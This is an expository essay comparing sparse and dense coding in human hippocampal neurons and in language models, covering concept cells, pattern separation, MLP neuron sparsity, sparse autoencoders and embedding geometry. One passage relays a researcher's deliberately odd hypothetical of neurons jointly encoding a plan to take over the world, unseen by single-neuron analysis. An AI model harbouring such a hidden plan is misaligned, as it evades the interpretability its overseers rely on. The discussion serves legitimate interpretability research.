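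Magyar and Collins count concepts broadly, including memories of single events, and use a million as an illustration. Since 0.06 per cent of a million is 600, the number of concepts a picture activates multiplied by the number of ensembles each cell belongs to must be 600. If a picture activates one concept, each cell belongs to 600 ensembles. If a picture of Jennifer Aniston activates ten, because it also brings to mind her co-stars and particular episodes of *Friends*, each cell belongs to 60. Each cell could belong to just one ensemble only if a picture activated 600 concepts.

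For the quiet majority, the conclusion that neurons are shared therefore depends on how many concepts people have. Waydo and colleagues used an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 recognisable objects. With 10,000 concepts, the numerator for the quiet majority is only 6, and six activated concepts per picture would account for it without any sharing. Magyar and Collins reply that this total is much too low, since people know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures seen in one day. For the busy minority, the total hardly matters, because even with 10,000 concepts the numerator is 240, far more than a glance at one picture is likely to bring to mind.

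### The dispute over pattern separation

In *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, Quian Quiroga (2020) argues that recordings from single human neurons contradict a view widely held by neuroscientists, that pattern separation is a basic function of the hippocampus. *Pattern separation* is the storage of similar memories in distinct sets of cells, which could keep those memories from being confused. For example, two lunches with the same friend in the same café involve nearly the same concepts, and if their ensembles overlapped as much, recalling one lunch could bring back the other. However, concept cells respond to overlapping sets of associated people and places, which pattern separation should keep apart. Quian Quiroga also argues that storing every combination of object and place in separate neurons would require too many neurons.

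In *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, Rolls (2021) answers that these recordings can't test the theory. In the theory, the dentate gyrus, an early stage of the hippocampus, separates patterns and passes them to a region called CA3, where connections between neurons bind the parts of an event into one memory. Quian Quiroga didn't compare these regions, and human recordings often don't identify them. Rolls adds that once someone has learned that a person was at a place, seeing either one recalls the whole event in CA3, so neurons should respond to both. A test of the theory would therefore need to show whether the person and the place had separate ensembles *before* learning. In the experiment by Ison and colleagues, the neurons of interest responded to only one picture of each pair before learning, but the team had chosen the pairs for that reason.

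Rolls also says that the human task wasn't a proper test of memory for events because patients often needed about six trials, but Ison and colleagues reported a median of two, which is close to one. Rolls's answer to the argument about combinations is stronger. The number of memories that a network like CA3 can store depends on how many connections each neuron receives from the others and on how sparse the patterns are, not on how many combinations of objects and places exist.

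Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether context affects neurons' responses, using two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that had initially responded to that person or place, 97 per cent showed no effect of context as patients learned the stories, and none showed an effect at recall. On this view, the same ensemble for the person takes part in both memories, along with ensembles for other elements such as the meeting place, according to a summary by ICREA (2025), a Catalan research institution.

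The result is strong evidence that concept cells ignore context. It is weaker evidence against pattern separation, because a neuron that fires only for one particular meeting might not have met the criteria for being counted. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) report what may be such neurons in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* found signs of sparse coding, but only for items that patients later remembered and only if the neurons' firing had risen when the item first appeared.

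*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pictures in different contexts. Largely separate groups of neurons represented the picture and the context, and coordinated activity between the groups supported memory for the combination. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since concept cells could respond the same way from one event to the next while other cells distinguished the events. This would be a compositional code in Thorpe's sense, and recalling two events at once would raise the binding problem.

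### Neurons that respond to many words

Recordings from patients listening to speech gave a very different result. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University asked whether the hippocampus represents a word's meaning as a vector with one entry per neuron (*A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They recorded hundreds of neurons while ten patients listened to about 45 minutes of stories. Single neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, and words that were close together in a language model's embedding tended to produce similar patterns across the neurons.

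*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes a larger study by the same group, with 498 neurons from 15 patients who heard 7,346 words in 47 minutes. The team took the vector that the language model GPT-2 assigns to each noun, reduced it to 100 numbers, and predicted each neuron's firing from a weighted combination of them. They found that many neurons were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things, whereas a neuron that specialised in one concept should respond most to related words. When the team sorted the population's activity into 13 components, the top words were more alike than chance would predict in only one component, no different from chance in eight, and significantly less alike than chance in four.

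Yan and Hayden interpret this as superposition, since nouns with unrelated meanings seldom occur together. However, the detailed maps of each neuron's preferences are the fitted model's predictions, because they cover 50,000 nouns, far more than the patients heard. The team got the same results with a model that favours sparse solutions, so the method is less likely to have created the broad responses.

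Individual neurons' preferences changed from story to story in all 15 patients, but the distances between the population's activity patterns for different words were partly preserved. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the distances in one story correlated with those in the other at 0.21 on average, compared with zero for mismatched words. This correlation accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance, but noise in the recordings would lower it even if the true distances were identical.

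The contrast between neurons' changing responses and the stable distances between concepts is even clearer in bilingual people. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (2026) examined patients fluent in English and Spanish as they listened, spoke on request and conversed freely. A few "translation neurons" responded similarly to equivalent words such as "earth" and "tierra". Most neurons had different preferences in the two languages, yet the distances between concepts stayed relatively stable. These distances resembled those in multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* reports that the recordings covered hundreds of neurons but only four patients, so the finding needs repeating in more people.

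Recordings from outside the hippocampus also show that neurons carry information about word meaning, but they provide less evidence about concept cells. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes a study of eight patients in natural conversation. The team could use the activity of hundreds of neurons in the frontotemporal cortex to predict the meaning and grammar of what a patient was about to say. Some neurons reflected single words, while others reflected the grouping of phrases into sentences. Such predictions can succeed with either a sparse or a dense code, so their success isn't evidence for one over the other.

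*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) found neurons in the left prefrontal cortex that were selective for particular kinds of meaning and whose responses to a word depended on the sentence. According to *semantic coding* (2024), a set of reading notes on that study, the recordings covered 133 neurons, and differences in their activity correlated at 0.17 with distances between word embeddings and at 0.36 with distances in a hierarchy of meanings. The hierarchy therefore described these neurons better than the embeddings did.

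### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring sparsity in different ways. Waydo and colleagues counted responses above a high threshold. Researchers who study graded firing often use a measure introduced by Rolls, Treves and colleagues, the square of a neuron's average firing rate divided by the average of its squared rates. For a neuron that is either fully on or silent, the two methods give the same result.

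Magyar and Collins point out that the two measures of sparsity can differ greatly for real neurons. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for one concept in 1,000, and otherwise averages 2 times a second with a standard deviation of 2. Its thresholded sparsity is 0.1 per cent. The other measure divides the square of the average rate, 2.018², by the average squared rate, 8.39, which gives 49 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the variable background firing. Magyar and Collins give this as a possible reason why the second measure averages 34 per cent in one set of neurons from the macaque hippocampus.

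Yan and Hayden report an average lifetime sparseness of 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across neurons. Their scale reverses the older one, so 1 means that a neuron fires for a single word and 0 means that it fires equally for all words. If their score is one minus the older measure, as the end points suggest, the neuron in the example would score 0.51, which is within one standard deviation of the average. An average of 0.37 therefore doesn't rule out rare, strong responses on top of ordinary background firing.

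A resemblance to an embedding also doesn't show that a code is dense. Suppose two concepts have the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each activates one of two neurons. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees, then adding 1 to every entry so that no firing rate is negative, gives (1.71, 1.71) and (0.29, 1.71). The patterns are as far apart as before, but both neurons are active for both concepts. In the bilingual study, distances were similarly preserved while the neurons' preferences changed.

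Yan and Hayden do have an argument against a purely sparse code. They simulated concept cells with sparsities from 0.2 to 1 per cent and found almost no correlation with GPT-2's distances. They followed the method of Waydo and colleagues, who assume that neurons respond independently, so the simulated cells had no tendency to respond to related concepts. De Falco and colleagues found such a tendency in real concept cells, but adding it to the simulation would not raise the correlation much. At a sparsity of 0.54 per cent, a word would activate fewer than three of 498 neurons, and only about one in eight pairs of associated words would share a neuron. Strong responses from so few cells could hardly reproduce the distances, so weaker, graded responses from many neurons probably account for most of the resemblance.

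The meaning of those graded responses is less certain. The stories contained about 2.6 words a second, and in the picture experiments, researchers counted responses that could last until a full second after the picture appeared. If neurons respond as slowly to words, activity caused by one word will spill over into the next two, which would make a neuron look less selective and more sensitive to context. Sound may also contribute, since Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, studied both acoustic and linguistic signals in these neurons. Katlowitz (2025) found information about the meaning of words, including upcoming ones, in the hippocampus of patients under anaesthesia, so experimenters can apparently extract meaning from hippocampal activity even when the patient is unable to use it.

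The experiments also sampled different neurons and concepts. Rey and colleagues started from cells that responded to a known person or place and found almost no effect of context, while the Baylor and Rice team analysed responses to a wide range of nouns and found effects of context in every patient. Yan and Hayden suggest a continuum that leaves room for concept cells, with isolated pictures favouring dedicated neurons and fast speech favouring polysemantic ones.

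The type of stimulus can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. The patterns across the population followed the categories, and a classifier trained on some of the pictures could identify the category of others not used in its training. Pictures can therefore produce an orderly, distributed pattern in the same region where researchers find highly selective cells.

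Concept cells also respond to language. PsyPost's *Concept cells and pronouns* describes an experiment in which Doris Dijksterhuis and colleagues recorded hippocampal neurons in 22 patients as they read. Cells that responded to a particular person became active again when a pronoun referred to that person. A more direct comparison would record the same neurons during a set of pictures and a long story about the people in them, and apply both measures of sparsity to each. If the cells that respond strongly to one person also contribute weakly to the pattern for thousands of other words, the sparse ensemble and the dense vector are two descriptions of the same neurons.

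## Whether language models' activations are dense or sparse

Human neurons can look sparse or dense depending on how researchers measure them. For language models, the answer also depends on which part of the network they measure. A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, passes information back and forth between a narrow vector, in which almost every entry is nonzero, and much wider layers, in which few neurons matter at a time. The narrow vector corresponds to the dense embeddings discussed in earlier sections. The wide layers more closely resemble the brain's neurons, and several studies from 2026 found them sparser and more orderly than most researchers had believed.

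Capacity here mainly means the simultaneous load.

### A narrow stream and wide layers

For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and updates by adding its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. The MLP expands the 4,096 numbers into 14,336, one for each *MLP neuron*, then compresses them back into 4,096.

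Each neuron takes the inner product of the stream with two lists of weights. If the results are *g* and *u*, the neuron's activation is

*h* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e^−*g*).

SiLU works as a gate. If *u* is 2, a *g* of 4 gives an activation of about 7.9, while a *g* of −4 gives about −0.14, which is close to zero but not exactly zero. Because *u* can be negative, activations can also be large and negative. Each neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

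Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read and write it would not change the model's output, so we can learn little about how many concepts it represents by counting its nonzero entries. Rotating the MLP neurons would change the output, because the gate acts on each neuron separately. Researchers call such coordinates a *privileged basis* and have some reason to expect features to align with them.

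Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of coordinates matters. In their main test, Llama had to choose the right verb form, for example continuing "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". The team used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for each of four versions of the task, and estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. They then let only the units with the largest contributions work normally, fixed all the others at their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Their main score was

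faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)],

where *m* is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. *M* is the intact model, *C* is the model with only the chosen units working, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen units account for the whole preference.

For the same faithfulness, sets of units chosen from the MLP activations could be about 100 times smaller than sets chosen from the MLP outputs. The outputs are the same activations compressed to 4,096 numbers, so the same computation looks sparse in the neurons' coordinates and dense in the residual stream's coordinates. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect score. The team counted a neuron separately at each token, so a five-token sentence has more than two million candidates. Two of Google's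 Gemma-2 models showed the same contrast between activations and outputs.

Verb agreement is an easy case, though, because the sentences in a pair differ only in number and the fixed neurons still supply their average activity. The 200 neurons therefore account for the difference between singular and plural, which is a small part of what the model represents about the sentence.

### The detour through autoencoders

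For years, most interpretability researchers considered single neurons too confusing to study. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many neurons in language models seemed just as polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks suggested that superposition was the reason. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier point that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the network represents features along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

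Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for better directions. An autoencoder converts a vector *x* of activations into a long list of feature strengths,

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc),

where the matrix *W*_enc and the constants *b* come from training.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, whose median score was 0 out of 14. A year later, Templeton and colleagues applied autoencoders to the residual stream of a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), they found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to most questions. In their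 largest autoencoder, fewer than 300 of the 34 million features were active on an average token. This made the residual stream look like the compressed sparse list that the case for equivalence describes.

However, an autoencoder's training forces its list of features to be sparse, so the list's sparsity alone doesn't show that the network's activations are sparse. Researchers also have to show that the features belong to the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated methods rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A likely reason is that text is itself sparse, since any passage contains few of the possible words, and a random network preserves much of that structure. The residual stream may still encode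 a sparse list of features, but finding interpretable features with an autoencoder is weak evidence that it does.

Arora and colleagues list other problems with autoencoders. An autoencoder leaves part of each vector unexplained. It can split one concept into several features, or let a specific feature absorb cases that belong to a general one, so that a feature for words beginning with A does not activate on some of those words. Autoencoders also often do worse than methods trained on labelled examples. In the verb task, sets of MLP neurons performed about as well as sets of autoencoder features of the same size, and required no extra training.

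### How few neurons matter at a time

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how sparse neuron activations are on language in general. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at every step raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2 (in natural-log units), that increase would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6 per cent on average.

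The remaining 7.8 per cent may be a much smaller fraction of the whole model, because each layer runs only about 9 of its roughly 257 experts for any one token. If the 92.2 per cent refers only to neurons in the experts that ran, the strong activations involve roughly 0.3 per cent of all the neurons. That is within the 0.2 to 1 per cent that Waydo and colleagues estimated for the human medial temporal lobe, but they counted large responses to pictures, whereas Tigges and colleagues counted activations whose removal does noticeable harm. The model's designers also built in much of its sparsity by limiting each token to a few experts.

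Removing the weak activations could seriously damage performance on harder tasks while raising average loss only slightly, because most tokens are easy to predict. In an Anthropic experiment on Claude, removing a small part of the activity left most next-word predictions unchanged but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. That experiment removed a different kind of activity, but it shows why reasoning should be tested as well as average loss.

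Arora and colleagues asked Llama a two-step question, the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that substantially affected the answer. They picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including two neurons for Texas, four for naming a capital and three for producing the word "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

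Small groups of neurons with a common role look much like ensembles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. In their other article, they used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so some of the useful information probably lay outside the chosen neurons.

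### Whether each neuron has one job

A layer in which few neurons fire could still be in superposition if each neuron served many unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes that this is common. A *pole* is one direction of a neuron's firing, positive or negative. The paper preliminarily estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2–4 per cent are not yet understood.

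Counting poles rather than neurons makes single jobs more common. Arora and colleagues describe a Llama neuron that fires positively for the English word "it" and negatively for various Russian nouns and pronouns. If each side counts as one job, this neuron contributes two single-job poles, although it responds to two rather different things. Treating the sides separately is reasonable because a later neuron can distinguish them by sign. But the 90 per cent figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of neurons have one meaning.

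Cammarata explains most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to cases similar to those it already detects. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

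Superposition and recursive generalization predict different things when a network runs out of neurons. Under superposition, the network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, its concepts become coarser, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car. Cammarata reports the second pattern in versions of InceptionV1, an older image model, across a 300-fold range of sizes. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100 per cent. These are strong results for one type of image model, but a language model has to represent far more names and facts that have no useful coarser version.

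Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay used too loose a definition of a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

Cammarata acknowledges in the essay that the figures depend on how weak an activation has to be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He considers the exact score less important than why things share a neuron. That is the right question for capacity, because the *Titanic* and steam engines often occur together, and a code that gives them the same neuron gains little of the extra room that superposition would provide.

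The rise from earlier figures is also smaller than it looks. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi points out that this isn't directly comparable with the 90 per cent figure. The models, tools and criteria all differ. A fairer comparison is with GPT-2 XL itself, where Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. Most of the rise remains when the model is the same, but better tools and looser criteria could both have contributed to it.

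Tigges and colleagues used criteria that depend less on judging whether a list of texts has a common theme. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later neurons use its output, then grouped its firings by these patterns. Most neurons had one such group, or one that had far more effect than the rest. The team also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong firings with values simulated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that they considered repairable, so the descriptions leave out a good part of what these neurons do.

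Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One Llama neuron fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence against superposition in the MLP neurons. But it covers only the part of a neuron's output that their method can translate into words, so it could miss mixtures of features that have no simple name.

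Nanda's more serious objection is that neurons may have further roles in combination. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does and still lack a complete picture. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a role in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A study of single neurons could find one clear meaning for each and miss the plan. Similarly, the red neuron in Thorpe's compositional code has one meaning but helps represent every red object. Finding one clear meaning per neuron therefore rules out arbitrary mixing within a neuron, but combinations of neurons could still carry many meanings.

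### The stream still has to share

If superposition (packing many directions into a small space) is rare in MLP neurons, the number of concepts they represent individually grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and about 3.3 million poles, two per neuron. If each pole represents one or two concepts, together they could represent a few million at most, and fewer if some poles represent the same concept.

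Llama's 32 layers have 458,752 MLP neurons in total, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 vectors for every dimension, so they can't all be perpendicular. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the vectors from different layers have to share the same space. The cleaner and more distinct the neurons are, the more features the stream must carry in superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also resemble the stream more than the MLP, because their bottleneck applies no gate to individual numbers.

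A rough calculation suggests that neurons and stored concepts can't correspond one to one. If 7.8 per cent of Llama's neurons mattered for each token, as in the Qwen model, about 1,100 would fire strongly in each layer and 36,000 across all layers. A stream of 4,096 numbers can't keep 36,000 strengths separate, and in theory its limit is probably a few hundred features. Many neurons must therefore contribute to the same features, as in the Texas group, or add information that later layers use and then overwrite.

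### Counting the words in Claude's workspace

It is hard to measure how many concepts the stream carries at once, because nobody has a complete list of its features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, counts only those concepts that a model could put into words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many brain processes can read.

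For each word in the vocabulary, the team wanted the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They calculated how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and averaged over positions and 1,000 texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all positions *t*′ at or after *t*.

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies *J*_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores, which gives one direction for each word. Averaging over many texts separates the model's general readiness to output a word from its use of that word in one particular sentence.

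The researchers then rebuilt the stream at a given position as well as they could from a few of these directions, adding more until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. Many autoencoder studies lacked this safeguard. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a median of about 25 active directions through the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Together, these directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions would.

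Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes the workspace as holding a few dozen concepts at a time. The number of independent concepts is probably smaller, because several word directions can represent one idea. After Claude read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

The team therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were present, meaning that they ranked among the top 25 words in the readout at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, and this number did not grow as the list went on. At a single layer, it was only one or two. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet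 read. The team interprets this as the model representing the category through its members, not as a memory for 80 separate words.

When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour was enough for colour words to dominate the readout, and most of the animals disappeared. While the list stayed within one category, words remained in the readout long after the model had read them, so new material, rather than the passage of time, displaced the old words. In another experiment, Claude could keep two concepts active at the same position when told to think about both, but had trouble solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while keeping another concept active.

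The words in the readout help determine the model's reports. To test this, the team split the vector for a concept into the part made of word directions, which accounted for only 6–7 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then used one part or the other to swap its choice for a different item. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they used the word directions, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder, scaled to the same strength.

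These numbers are far below the few hundred concepts that such a stream could carry in theory, but they don't count everything in the stream. At least nine-tenths of the variance lies outside the workspace, and this part appears to include grammar, bookkeeping and other features that the model uses but cannot report. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many names and phrases. Twenty-five therefore measures how much the model holds ready for flexible use, and is a poor guide to the total number of features in the stream.

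The count also covers only one position in the text. A word that has dropped out of the readout at the latest comma may still be in the vector for the token where the model read it, and attention can retrieve it from there. So the transformer's total load grows with the length of the text, even though the workspace at each position stays small.

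## How language models place related concepts

Language models learn associations from text, such as the one between "shark" and "whale", and represent many of them by giving related words similar vectors. Capacity here means the range of associations that similarity can express, and whether it can indicate an association's type as well as its strength.

### From word counts to vectors

Words with related meanings tend to occur near the same other words, which linguists call the *distributional hypothesis*. An embedding method can therefore learn about meaning by counting. Suppose a toy text contains only four words, all equally common, and yields 10,000 pairs of neighbouring words:

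| | Paris | France | Tokyo | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1,200 | 800 | 300 | 200 |
| France | 800 | 1,200 | 200 | 300 |
| Tokyo | 300 | 200 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Japan | 200 | 300 | 800 | 1,200 |

If the words came in random order, every cell would contain about 625 pairs. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of two words compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

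PMI(*i*, *j*) = ln [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))].

For Paris and France this is ln(800/625), or 0.25. For Paris and Tokyo it is −0.73, and for Paris and Japan −1.14. *Factorising* the table means finding vectors whose inner products reproduce these values. Apart from a constant of −0.24 that applies to every pair, two numbers per word are enough:

- Paris (0.83, 0.45)
- France (0.83, −0.45)
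- Tokyo (−0.83, 0.45)
- Japan (−0.83, −0.45)

The inner product of Paris and France is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49, and adding −0.24 gives back 0.25. Each word's first number separates French places from Japanese ones, and its second separates capitals from countries. Both distinctions come from a table of counts, which was the only input. With only one number per word, the best approximation would keep the stronger distinction, between French and Japanese places, and Paris and France would become identical.

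*Word2vec*, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns vectors directly from text without building the table. It adjusts them to raise the inner products of neighbouring words and lower those of randomly paired words. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that the ideal inner products are essentially the PMI values. But vectors of a few hundred numbers can't exactly reproduce a table for thousands of words, so it remained unclear which approximation word2vec learns.

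Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a slightly simplified version of word2vec. Its training finds the best approximation to a different table,

*M*\*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)].

*M*\* is close to PMI for pairs that occur about as often as chance predicts. For pairs that never occur together, PMI falls to minus infinity, while *M*\* stops at −2, so rare pairs don't dominate the approximation. The team used 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Vectors from factorising *M*\* scored 66.3 per cent on a standard set of analogy questions, compared with 68.0 per cent for word2vec and 8.4 per cent for vectors from factorising PMI directly. Training learns directions one at a time,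 starting with the strongest. The first three corresponded to the broad topics of biography, government and geography.

### Relations as offsets

Mikolov and colleagues also found that the difference between two word vectors can represent a relation. In the toy example, Paris minus France is (0, 0.90), and so is Tokyo minus Japan. Adding that difference to Japan gives Tokyo. The direction of the difference distinguishes types of relation, so the direction from country to capital is not the same as the direction from France to Japan. Reversing a relation reverses the sign of the difference. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) describes it as a mystery that such different embedding methods produced the same linear structure.

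Later work looked for the cause in the counts. According to *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), one conjecture was that *a* is to *b* as *x* is to *y* when

*p*(*w*|*a*) / *p*(*w*|*b*) ≈ *p*(*w*|*x*) / *p*(*w*|*y*)

for every word *w*, where *p*(*w*|*a*) is the chance of finding *w* near *a*. The toy table meets this condition. The word "Paris" is 1.5 times as common near Paris as near France (1,200 against 800), and also 1.5 times as common near Tokyo as near Japan (300 against 200).

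Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why real text might meet it. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add. If both values of each attribute are equally common,

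PMI(*i*, *j*) = constant + Σ γ*_k* α*_i,k* α*_j,k*,

where α is +1 or −1 for each attribute *k* of a word and γ measures how strongly the attribute affects the word's neighbours. Each attribute then gets its own direction, and changing it moves every word by the same amount. The toy table follows this formula with two attributes.

With twenty attributes, this code can distinguish about a million words in 20 dimensions. A relation that changes one attribute needs only one direction, no matter how many pairs of words it links. This is Thorpe's compositional code in different coordinates, and like Thorpe's, it can express only associations that follow from the attributes.

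The structure is also robust to noise and missing data. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 per cent of the possible words and added noise, and the analogies still worked very well. In counts from Wikipedia, they erased every co-occurrence between the two words of each pair in a given type of analogy, such as "king" with "queen". Accuracy hardly fell, because thousands of other words still carry information about gender or royalty.

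However, real offsets are only roughly parallel. Even word2vec got about a third of the analogy questions wrong in the comparison by Karkada and colleagues. For groups of about 30 word pairs with the same relation, they found the offsets behaved like one shared direction plus random differences. Adding dimensions first strengthened the shared direction, then mostly added noise. Accuracy can still stay high because extra dimensions also spread the words apart. Tokyo may remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France even as the error grows, so the offsets are less parallel than a good analogy score suggests.

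The attribute model doesn't fit words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that apply only to some kinds of thing. A single offset also can't represent a relation like "mother of", because the differences between people and their mothers follow no common pattern.

### Circles, maps and hierarchies

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A single direction would put January and December at opposite ends, even though January follows December.

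Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to word counts. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, whichever months they are. Factorising a table with this symmetry gives coordinates that rise and fall as sines and cosines, and the strongest pair of coordinates places month *t* at

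(cos 30*t*°, sin 30*t*°).

In these two dimensions, the cosine is 0.87 between neighbouring months, 0 between months a quarter of a year apart, and −1 between opposite months. Two numbers per month therefore encode a graded relation for each of the 66 pairs. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, with ripples from the weaker coordinates. The predictions matched word embeddings and the internal vectors of large language models.

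The team then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months (excluding the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach", supplied enough information to reconstruct the circle. Two words that never occurred together can therefore still be similar, as long as enough other words connect them.

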